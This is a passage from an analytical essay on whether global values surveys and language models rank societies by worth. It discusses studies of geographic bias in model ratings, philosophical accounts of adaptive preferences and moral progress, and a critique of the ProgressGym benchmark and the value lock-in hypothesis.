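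Averages can hide people who have no such ranking in mind, so the researchers also calculated a correlation for each respondent. The median ranged from 0.57 in Nepal to 0.92 among Taiwanese university students. In Malawi, a tenth of respondents had correlations below 0.1, possibly because they had a different idea of development or knew little about the countries.

Local politics affected some of the ratings. The Taiwanese students gave China 5.1, while its average in the other surveys was never below 6.9. Albanians gave their own country 3.1, much lower than its position in the United Nations index would suggest. Thornton and colleagues doubt that many respondents could have found the Central African Republic on a map or named its capital, so the agreement is still remarkable. Respondents probably had a general impression of which countries were developed, rather than detailed knowledge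 of each.

These surveys are a limited explanation for what models do. Several covered only part of a country, such as one rural area of Malawi or a single university in Taiwan. The questions were about development, not religion or tolerance, and respondents in the Middle East rated the United Arab Emirates' development between 7.2 and 8.2. Thornton and colleagues also didn't ask whether people thought the ranking was good or just. A Nepali farmer could rate Japan far above Nepal and still think Nepalis treat their parents better.

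*Developmental Idealism in Internet Search Data* examined the phrases that Google suggests when someone begins typing a query about a country. The phrases were more positive for countries that rank high on development indices than for those that rank low. If web pages contain similar associations, a model trained on them could learn to connect development with merit.

### Models that rate people and places

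One way to test whether a model ranks societies by worth is to ask it to rate them. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. Some ratings concerned facts, such as the infant mortality rate, and others concerned how likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working the residents were on average.

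All five models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. Manvi and colleagues compared the models' ratings with infant survival, a rough measure of living conditions. Intelligence ratings from Google's Gemini Pro had a rank correlation of 0.67 with infant survival, compared with 0.18 for Meta's Llama 2. For morality ratings, the correlation was 0.63 for Gemini Pro and 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo.

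GPT-4 Turbo looked less fair when the researchers averaged the possible first digits of its rating, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking its most likely rating. Its correlation for morality rose from 0.10 to 0.55. The model usually gave much the same rating everywhere, but its probabilities tilted slightly in favour of places where more infants survived.

A rank correlation doesn't show whether the differences are large. A model that rated every place between 5.00 and 5.02 could have a perfect correlation. Manvi and colleagues therefore used a bias score that takes the size of the differences into account:

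B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of requests the model answered. With ρ = 0.6 and no refusals, a model scores 0.6 if its ratings differ from their mean by 1 point on average, and 0.012 if they differ by 0.02 points. Refusing half the requests cuts the score to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Across the five traits, the average score was 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2.

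For a later study, *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. Each query named two places and asked, for example, which had smarter people, and the model had to choose one. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* reports that the model tended to choose richer regions as "better", "smarter" and "happier". According to Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, African countries ranked lowest when the model was asked which country is smarter.

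Some of these answers are better evidence of bias than others. A model that picks the happier country may be reporting a fact, since surveys measure happiness, but no survey could establish which country is "better". Forced choice can also make preferences look stronger than they are, because a model that only very slightly prefers Germany to Brazil could name Germany every time. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that their format suppresses ambiguity and nuance.

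The results can also run in the opposite direction. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used models' choices between many outcomes to infer the relative value they place on lives in different countries. It fitted a curve for each country, with utility rising with the logarithm of the number of lives, and used the curves to calculate exchange rates. If the utility of N lives were ln(N) + 1 for country A and ln(N) for country B, one life in A would be worth about 2.7 lives in B, because ln(2.7) is about 1.

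By this method, GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, which is roughly the reverse of a ranking by wealth. So a model's choices about whose lives to save can rank countries differently from its choices about whose people are smarter, though this compares GPT-4o with the smaller model in *The silicon gaze*. The setting may also matter. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) is about how, in the words of its subtitle, "deployment context reshapes model-level preferences and values".

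Researchers also disagree about what an unbiased model would do. Manvi and colleagues think a fair model should give people everywhere the same morality rating, answer at random or refuse to answer. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) instead defines bias as the gap between a country's actual characteristics and the model's depiction of them, because countries behave differently in international relations. The second standard suits questions with a measurable answer, such as what share of Jordanians think divorce is justifiable, but applying it to how moral Jordanians are would require first settling what counts as moral.

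### From popular belief to model answers

One possible explanation for all these results is that people around the world share a ranking of countries and express it in text on the web. Models trained on that text would then rate people by the ranking and predict that every society will move up it. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. The surveys by Thornton and colleagues support the idea that people in many countries share the ranking. The search study offers some evidence that the ranking appears online, although it examined search suggestions rather than training text.

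None of the studies discussed here tested whether language models learn the ranking from their training text. A study could test this by training two small models on the same text, but removing from one model's copy the passages that describe poor countries as backward or behind. If both models then rated people in poor countries equally low, those passages could not be the main cause.

Tests of the ratings themselves have found that models favour richer places, but the strength of this bias varied greatly between models, and GPT-4o did not value lives in richer places more highly. It is also unclear what the models were responding to. High infant survival often goes with secular and self-expressive values, but not in a country like Qatar, which is rich and very traditional. A model should therefore rate Qataris highly if it favours wealth, but not if it favours those values.

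The ratings and the assumptions about change may be unconnected. The models that Manvi and colleagues tested were several generations older than those in the study of change, and a model could rate people in rich countries more highly without predicting that poor countries will become like rich ones. Researchers could test for a connection by having one current model rate the people of the same 40 countries and estimate how each country's values have changed.

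## Whether an earlier stage is a worse one

Suppose the theory of stages were right in its strongest form, so that Jordanians today stand where Swedes stood a century ago and will eventually answer the ten questions as Swedes do now. Jordanians' present values would not be worse just because they come earlier.

### From insecurity to worth

The scarcity hypothesis offers a better route from stage to worth, because it explains the earlier values by something bad. The argument would go like this:

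1. People hold survival values largely because they grew up insecure.
2. Growing up insecure is bad for people.
3. Values that people hold because of bad conditions are less worth representing than the values they would hold in good conditions.
4. Therefore, survival values are less worth representing, whether in a language model or anywhere else.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim that survey research partly supports. Premise 2 is a value judgment, but hardly anyone rejects it. *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (Blog of the APA, 2021) reports that, by some estimates, the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648 killed 20 percent of Europe's population through violence, famine and disease. Later Europeans were fortunate to escape such conditions, whatever we think of their values.

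Premise 3 is the step that needs a moral argument, and as it stands it is false. Someone whose family went hungry may believe for the rest of her life that nobody should waste food or turn away a hungry stranger. A man may oppose torture because he survived it. Bad conditions produced both convictions, yet both deserve representation as much as any other.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, come close to this argument but replace premise 3 with a claim about consequences. They oppose training AI on whatever values a population holds. Their main example is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get jobs and services in the Arab world. They call such preferences "rational adaptations to extractive institutions, not character defects". In their view, an AI that helped people adapt in this way would strengthen the institutions that made the adaptation necessary.

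This is a better argument, because it doesn't discredit a value for its origin. It still needs evidence that people hold the value. Kazeev and Phan report that about nine in ten World Values Survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through *wasta* was common. But people can say that a practice is common and still hate it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which puts moral questions to AI models confined to particular historical periods, excludes questions that ask for a fact, a report or a prediction, because the answers don't reveal a moral evaluation. It is more relevant that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe was never justifiable.

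### Security is a cause too

If insecurity explains why some people hold survival values, then security explains why others hold self-expression values. A Swede who ranks free speech above stable prices grew up with enough money not to worry about prices. This kind of causal explanation therefore discredits both her values and those of a Jordanian who ranks stable prices first, or it discredits neither.

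The two may not even disagree. Suppose that a person's well-being is

W = √s + √f

where s is how much security she has and f how much freedom. The value of a little more security is then 1/(2√s), and the value of a little more freedom is 1/(2√f). For a farmer with s = 1 and f = 4, extra security is worth 0.5 and extra freedom 0.25. For a lawyer with s = 16 and f = 4, extra security is worth 0.125 and extra freedom still 0.25. The farmer puts security first and the lawyer puts freedom first, although the same formula describes what is good for both. Ranking the lawyer's priorities above the farmer's would be like ranking a thirsty person's wish for water below a hungry person's wish for bread.

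This works well for the post-materialism index, which asks people to choose between good things, but less well for the question about homosexuality. Insecurity gives the farmer a reason to want order and stable prices, but not to condemn her gay neighbour, who has no effect on the harvest. It may explain why she condemns him, but it doesn't make her right to do so. To show that she is wrong, we have to consider what she owes him, and her childhood is irrelevant to that.

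Defending premise 3 would therefore require showing that insecurity makes people's values less trustworthy in a way that security doesn't. Two bodies of philosophical work might help.

### Adaptive preferences

The first concerns people who come to want less because they can't have more. Philosophers call the result an *adaptive preference*. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5 percent of widows did, although their position in Indian society was particularly bad. Sen concluded that a person's own report can be a poor guide to how she is doing, since someone with no hope of improvement may learn not to complain.

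The philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended this in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, after which they began to demand water and electricity. Nussbaum compares preferences with a list of things that every person should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and taking part in politics. On her view, the women's earlier lack of anger did not justify leaving them without clean water.

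This breaks the symmetry, because adaptation to deprivation can hide a loss that the person would recognize if she had a real alternative. But an outsider who dislikes a poor woman's opinion can easily abuse this idea by calling her opinion adaptive and refusing to listen. Serene Khader tried to prevent this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we would expect it to change under better ones.

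Khader also argues that such people can think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may have worked out that his goodwill is her best protection, in which case she has made a sensible choice among terrible options. Khader thinks the right response is to improve her options and ask her what she wants, because people often misread a preference they see only from a distance.

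Few answers on the cultural map meet all three conditions. A poor family's preference for stable prices helps the family flourish, so it fails the first. Condemning homosexuality mainly harms other people, except when a gay person has learned to condemn himself. Attachment to God may fail the third condition, if decades of wealth in the Gulf states haven't weakened it, and many believers would say it fails the first as well. The belief that a university education matters less for girls is a better candidate, at least when a girl holds it about herself. That question is in Welzel's emancipative index but isn't one of the map's ten questions.

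People in rich countries can also adapt to bad conditions. Kazeev and Phan point out that in Western Europe and several rich English-speaking countries, people under 25 now have lower well-being than people of that age had twenty years ago. A lonely student in Stockholm who says she prefers scrolling on her phone to seeing friends may have adapted in this way, even though Sweden is near the upper right of the map.

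### Inclusive morality and favourable conditions

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer another way to break the symmetry in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They ask how human beings, who evolved in small competing groups, came to accept moral duties to strangers and even to animals, and argue that human morality is flexible. When people detect signs of danger, such as disease, hunger or hostile outsiders, they tend to restrict their concern to their own group. When these signs are absent, a more inclusive morality becomes possible. Buchanan and Powell compare this with the water flea, which grows a protective helmet only if it detects chemical traces of predators.

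So far this resembles the scarcity hypothesis, and the symmetry remains, since a flea without a helmet is as much a product of its environment as a flea with one. But Buchanan and Powell add that people can reflect on their moral rules and revise them, and that favourable conditions give them more room to do so, which would break the symmetry. A tired juror and a rested juror both owe their state of mind to how they slept, yet we have reason to trust the rested one more, because sleep improves judgment. If security similarly improves moral judgment, the values of secure people deserve some extra weight.

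It is hard to establish whether safety improves people's moral judgment. Safety removes some distortions, such as panic and the wish for a scapegoat, but comfort introduces others. A wealthy shopper can go for years without thinking about how the animals she eats lived, and someone who has never needed help from relatives may underestimate what people owe their parents. Signs of danger can also be accurate, and people who close ranks during a real epidemic aren't necessarily reasoning badly.

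The account also covers less than the map does, since it concerns whom people include in their moral concern, not how secular they are. Eighteenth-century Quakers, who were among the earliest organized opponents of slavery, would have rated the importance of God 10 out of 10. Buchanan and Powell also don't think that a later stage is automatically better. They warn that inclusive attitudes can collapse when conditions worsen, or when a politician, by describing immigrants as parasites or invaders, persuades people that conditions have worsened.

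### Living in the same time

Both accounts are attempts to find something wrong with values that people form under bad conditions. Some critics think it is already a mistake to call such values an earlier stage.

The anthropologist Johannes Fabian made this case against his own discipline in *Time and the Other* (1983). Anthropologists in the field talk, eat and argue with people, but later write about them as "primitive" or "traditional", as though they lived in the past. Fabian called this the *denial of coevalness*, meaning the refusal to treat other people as living at the same time as oneself. He thought it helped to justify colonial rule, since people seen as living in the past could be denied a say in how the present was run.

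Survey research has a similar gap between the interview and the report. An interviewer in Amman and the woman who answers her questions live in the same city at the same time. The woman may have a cousin in Malmö and firm opinions about how Swedes live, and her views about religion may depend partly on how she thinks a secular country has turned out. No Swedish farmer of 1900 had formed his views that way. An analyst who assigns her answers to an earlier stage leaves out these facts.

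Fabian's argument shows that describing people as being at an earlier stage can be false, and that it excludes them from a conversation they are entitled to join. It doesn't show that the woman's granddaughters will share her views, or that her views are right. If we take her seriously as a contemporary, we can also tell her that we think she is mistaken and hear her reply, as people usually do with their equals.

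The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty was more concerned with how the idea of stages is used in politics. In *Provincializing Europe* (2000), he described the habit of thinking that things happen first in Europe and then elsewhere. John Stuart Mill thought that self-government was the best form of rule but that Indians were not yet civilized enough for it. Chakrabarty compared this to putting people in a waiting room. Indian nationalists answered that they wanted self-rule now, and independent India gave every adult the vote when most adults there couldn't read. Chakrabarty objected to making people outside Europe wait for citizenship and equality, but he didn't reject these European ideas, which he called both indispensable and inadequate.

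Inglehart and Welzel are open to a version of this criticism. Their *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* concludes that a country can't become an effective democracy simply by adopting the right constitution, citing Weimar Germany and Iraq. Welzel's *Freedom Rising* adds that many people who say they want democracy live without it because their desire for it doesn't come with emancipative values. A reader could easily move from these claims to "not yet". But Inglehart and Welzel were forecasting which institutions last, whereas Mill was deciding who should be allowed to have them. Chakrabarty's history shows how readily people with power have treated such forecasts as permission to deny others those institutions, though it doesn't refute the forecast itself.

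An AI developer could similarly reason that Jordanians' present values will fade as the country grows richer, so a model need not represent those values. This would give living people's views less weight because their great-grandchildren may not share them. Swedes' great-grandchildren will probably also disagree with them on some things, but few people would accept that as a reason to ignore Swedes' views.

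### The moral defence of emancipation

Some values may still be better than others, regardless of what produced them or when they arrived. Welzel defends such a view in *Freedom Rising*, starting from the claim that all human beings want to live free from domination by others. He argues that emancipative values support that freedom for everyone, so a society where they are widespread gives people more of what people everywhere already want. He denies that there is anything specifically Western about this.

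Welzel attributes the early lead of high-scoring societies to their moderately cold climate, year-round rain and navigable rivers. Farmers there didn't depend on a ruler who controlled the irrigation, so they started with more independence. If he is right, Swedes can take little credit for their emancipative values.

Inglehart and Welzel expect publics that adopt self-expression values to become more humane without becoming more egocentric, despite a common worry that such values make people selfish. They report in their 2005 book that these values are largely the same as what psychologists' scales of individualism and autonomy measure, but they also found that the values include an aversion to discrimination.

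Welzel's starting point is not enough to establish his conclusion. A man can want to be free of domination and also want to dominate his wife. To get from his desire for his own freedom to support for hers, we need the premise that her freedom matters as much as his. This is a moral premise, but there are good arguments for it, and most people who read about values surveys will accept it.

### Who loses if nobody ranks

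Given these difficulties, a researcher might prefer to represent each society's values without judging them, but this policy harms some people in those societies. When a model answers as "Jordan" would, it gives the average respondent's view, which a gay man in Amman or a girl whose father wants to take her out of school is unlikely to share. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that outsiders who defer to a culture often defer to its older men, because those men speak for it.

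Kazeev and Phan support the same objection with figures. Consensual sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries. About 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and about 30 percent of adults think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Kazeev and Phan argue that a model that accurately reproduces each population's usual view of women, outsiders or religious minorities offers a choice of prejudices rather than removing them.

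They are surely right that someone has to decide which popular views a model shouldn't adopt, and that it is better to do this openly. But their own standard rules out less than they want it to. They propose a "floor" of four requirements (competence, factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law), and they say that each can be checked against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy rules out telling a user that same-sex attraction is a disease, but not telling him that acting on it is wrong, because that is not a medical claim. The rule of law, which they define as the predictable and uniform application of rules, is compatible with a law that imprisons all gay men, as long as it is applied predictably and uniformly. Such a law is wrong because gay people are entitled to equal treatment, a principle that isn't on the list.

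If we add it, we have an order of worth on the question of homosexuality. This is a long way from an order of worth on the map. The horizontal axis combines that question with happiness, trust, petitions and post-materialism, and approving of one doesn't commit us to the rest. Suppose the five count equally and that over twenty years a country changes by the following standardized amounts:

happiness +0.8, trust +0.6, petitions +0.4, post-materialism +0.2, acceptance of homosexuality −1.0

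The total is +1.0, so the country moves toward self-expression while life gets worse for its gay citizens. Someone who cared about them and used the axis as a guide would approve of this change. None of the map's ten questions is directly about equality between women and men, so someone who cares about that equality has even less reason to prefer one end of either axis. The vertical axis includes a question on abortion, but it also includes questions on God and national pride, and an Argentine campaigner for abortion rights may be devout and proud of her or his country.

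In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2018), Khader argues that feminists should oppose sexist oppression without assuming that tradition itself oppresses women. A woman can rely on her religious community, and even on its scriptures, when she demands an education, but her faith and her demand appear opposed on the map.

Kazeev and Phan, who rank without hesitation, don't rank whole axes either. They count the choice between individualism and collectivism among the "legitimate value tradeoffs" on which an AI should adapt to its users, and say that career advice assuming individualism is incompetent if the user is a collectivist. Welzel's index is easier to endorse as a whole than the map's axes, because all its questions concern freedom, equality or a say in decisions. But it is an average, so a rise in support for imagination in children can hide a fall in support for equal rights.

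### An AI project that assumes moral progress

Most of the AI studies that use the map avoid saying that one end is better. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, make moral progress the goal. They worry that a chatbot which learns today's values and repeats them to millions of people could stop those values from improving, as a persuasive machine trained in 1700 to approve of slavery could have done. They call this *value lock-in* and want AI systems to learn how morality has improved so that the systems can help it keep improving.

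The method starts with 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, Qiu and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's texts, to stand in for people of the time. They asked these models thousands of moral questions and condensed each model's answers into a list of 19 numbers, such as how likely the model is to choose honesty over another moral rule. Two sets of values can then be compared by calculating how similar their lists are, with a maximum score of 1. Researchers can use this to test a training method on three tasks.

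| Task | What the AI should do | Best total | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | Match the values of the current century | 7.03 | 8 |
| PG-Predict | Match the values of later centuries | 31.68 | 45 |
| PG-Coevolve | Influence simulated people so that they come to resemble later centuries | 38.96 | 45 |

For the second and third tasks, the score for a set of values is

S = Σₘ maxₖ≥ₘ simₖ

where simₖ is its similarity to century k. For each century m, the score takes the best match from that century onward, and then adds these up. With three centuries and similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8. With the same similarities in reverse order, it is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. Resembling the last century earns half as much again as resembling the first.

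Qiu and colleagues say that they take a "strictly value-neutral approach to moral progress", and in one sense they do, because the formula doesn't specify what progress consists of. But it does treat later values as better than earlier ones. If the historical record had stopped in 1750, the formula would have rewarded a model for approving of the slave trade, which English merchants had greatly expanded since 1600. The third task measures closeness to later texts, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as measuring "progress (as opposed to backwardness)".

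The paper cites three studies to support its claim that values have moved toward "ideal morality". One is the combined data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study from 1981 to 1997. Those surveys can show that Swedes became more tolerant of divorce, but not that tolerance is part of ideal morality. They also cover less than two decades of the millennium in the paper's title. The citation may be a mistake, since the paper also cites the same dataset as the source of an unrelated psychological questionnaire.

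A more serious argument for trusting the long trend comes from the philosopher Michael Huemer, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress*. He observes that attitudes to slavery, torture, execution, women's suffrage and many other matters have moved in a liberal direction in nearly every country over a very long time. He thinks the best explanation is that there are moral truths and people are gradually discovering them. If so, later views would be better on average, and a formula that favours them would make some sense.

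The scarcity hypothesis is a rival explanation of the same trend. If people become more liberal as they grow safer, they would have done so whether or not liberal views were true. The trend is also less general than Huemer says, at least on sexual and family matters, where Jackson and Medvedev found little average change in Asia and Africa over forty years. His case is much stronger on slavery and torture, but we hardly need the trend there, because the arguments against slavery are more convincing.

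### What the historical models learned

ProgressGym also has practical problems, several of which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. About 99.9 percent of the documents are in English, so the "millennium of moral progress" is largely that of English-speaking countries. Anyone who applied ProgressGym's results worldwide would be using England's past as a substitute for everyone's, much as nineteenth-century scholars used other societies as a substitute for Europe's past.

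The researchers cleaned the old texts by having a small modern language model correct them and translate them into modern English, which could have introduced modern attitudes. One sample answer suggests that the resulting models are not very medieval. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model wrote that "in many monarchies" people often considered the king to be appointed by God. This sounds like a textbook, whereas a subject of Henry III would probably have said that God had appointed the king.

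On basic moral questions, the models for different centuries were very similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some parts of morality have changed little, but they also acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends. In either case, an AI could score well by resembling the models for all nine centuries, without having learned anything about moral change.

The forecasts extended past trends in a straight line. If the simulated people of one century preferred response A to response B (scored −1) and those of the next preferred B to A (+1), the forecast for the following century was +3, and the researchers would include the preference for B three times in the training data. Under one of their two training methods, forecasting did slightly worse than keeping up with the present, even on the task that rewards prediction. They describe all these results as exploratory.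 They also note that extending old trends can't produce new moral concepts, which seem to have been important in the past. For example, extrapolating from medieval attitudes to villeins would not have produced the idea of human rights.

### From progress to lock-in

In the unfunded proposal *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu wrote that human values have made "huge, continual progress over the past millennium" and that we are still fundamentally confused about the foundations of ethics. These claims are compatible, because we can know that ending slavery was an improvement without a complete theory of improvement. But they don't support a formula that rewards every change since 1221, and our confusion is a reason to judge each change separately.

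His later work relies less on progress. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study how users and a chatbot might talk each other into a shared mistake. In their mathematical model, each person forms an estimate of some unknown quantity, the chatbot learns from everyone's estimates, and everyone learns from the chatbot. People don't realize that its opinion already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice, and then again in the next round. If there are n users, the chatbot gives each user's belief a weight a, and each user gives the chatbot's a weight b, the group settles on a false belief whenever

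n × a × b > 1

A group of 100 users is certain to go wrong if the weights are 0.2, which makes the product 4, but finds the truth if they are 0.05, which makes it 0.25. In a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, users' messages became less diverse after OpenAI released new versions, although diversity sometimes rose over time.

People can worry about losing moral diversity without believing that the twenty-first century is morally better than the thirteenth. But less diversity isn't always bad. If everyone came to agree that slavery is wrong, moral opinion would be less diverse, and better. The mathematical model assumes a correct answer, so beliefs can be judged false against it. For moral questions, someone would still have to say which agreements are bad.

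### Compared with a benchmark that only describes

Johnson designed the World Values Benchmark only to describe a model's values, and its scores don't depend on any ordering. Swapping the dates of two surveys would not change PaLM's divergence from the French. In ProgressGym, however, swapping the first and last centuries would reverse much of what the score rewards.

*Time Machine Experiments* shows that eras can be compared without a claim about progress. Its two models took opposite sides on ten of twelve contested moral positions. The direction of the difference matched historical evidence on five of the eight items checked. Random guessing would do at least that well more than a third of the time, so the models are uncertain evidence of how people used to think. Their historical accuracy can be judged without deciding which era was better.

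A descriptive benchmark stops being neutral when a developer trains a model to do well on it, because the developer is then assuming that a model should agree with the population it serves. That is a bad idea for some of the views in the survey. In ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues assume instead that a model should agree with people who come later, and they state this openly in the paper's title, where readers can dispute it.
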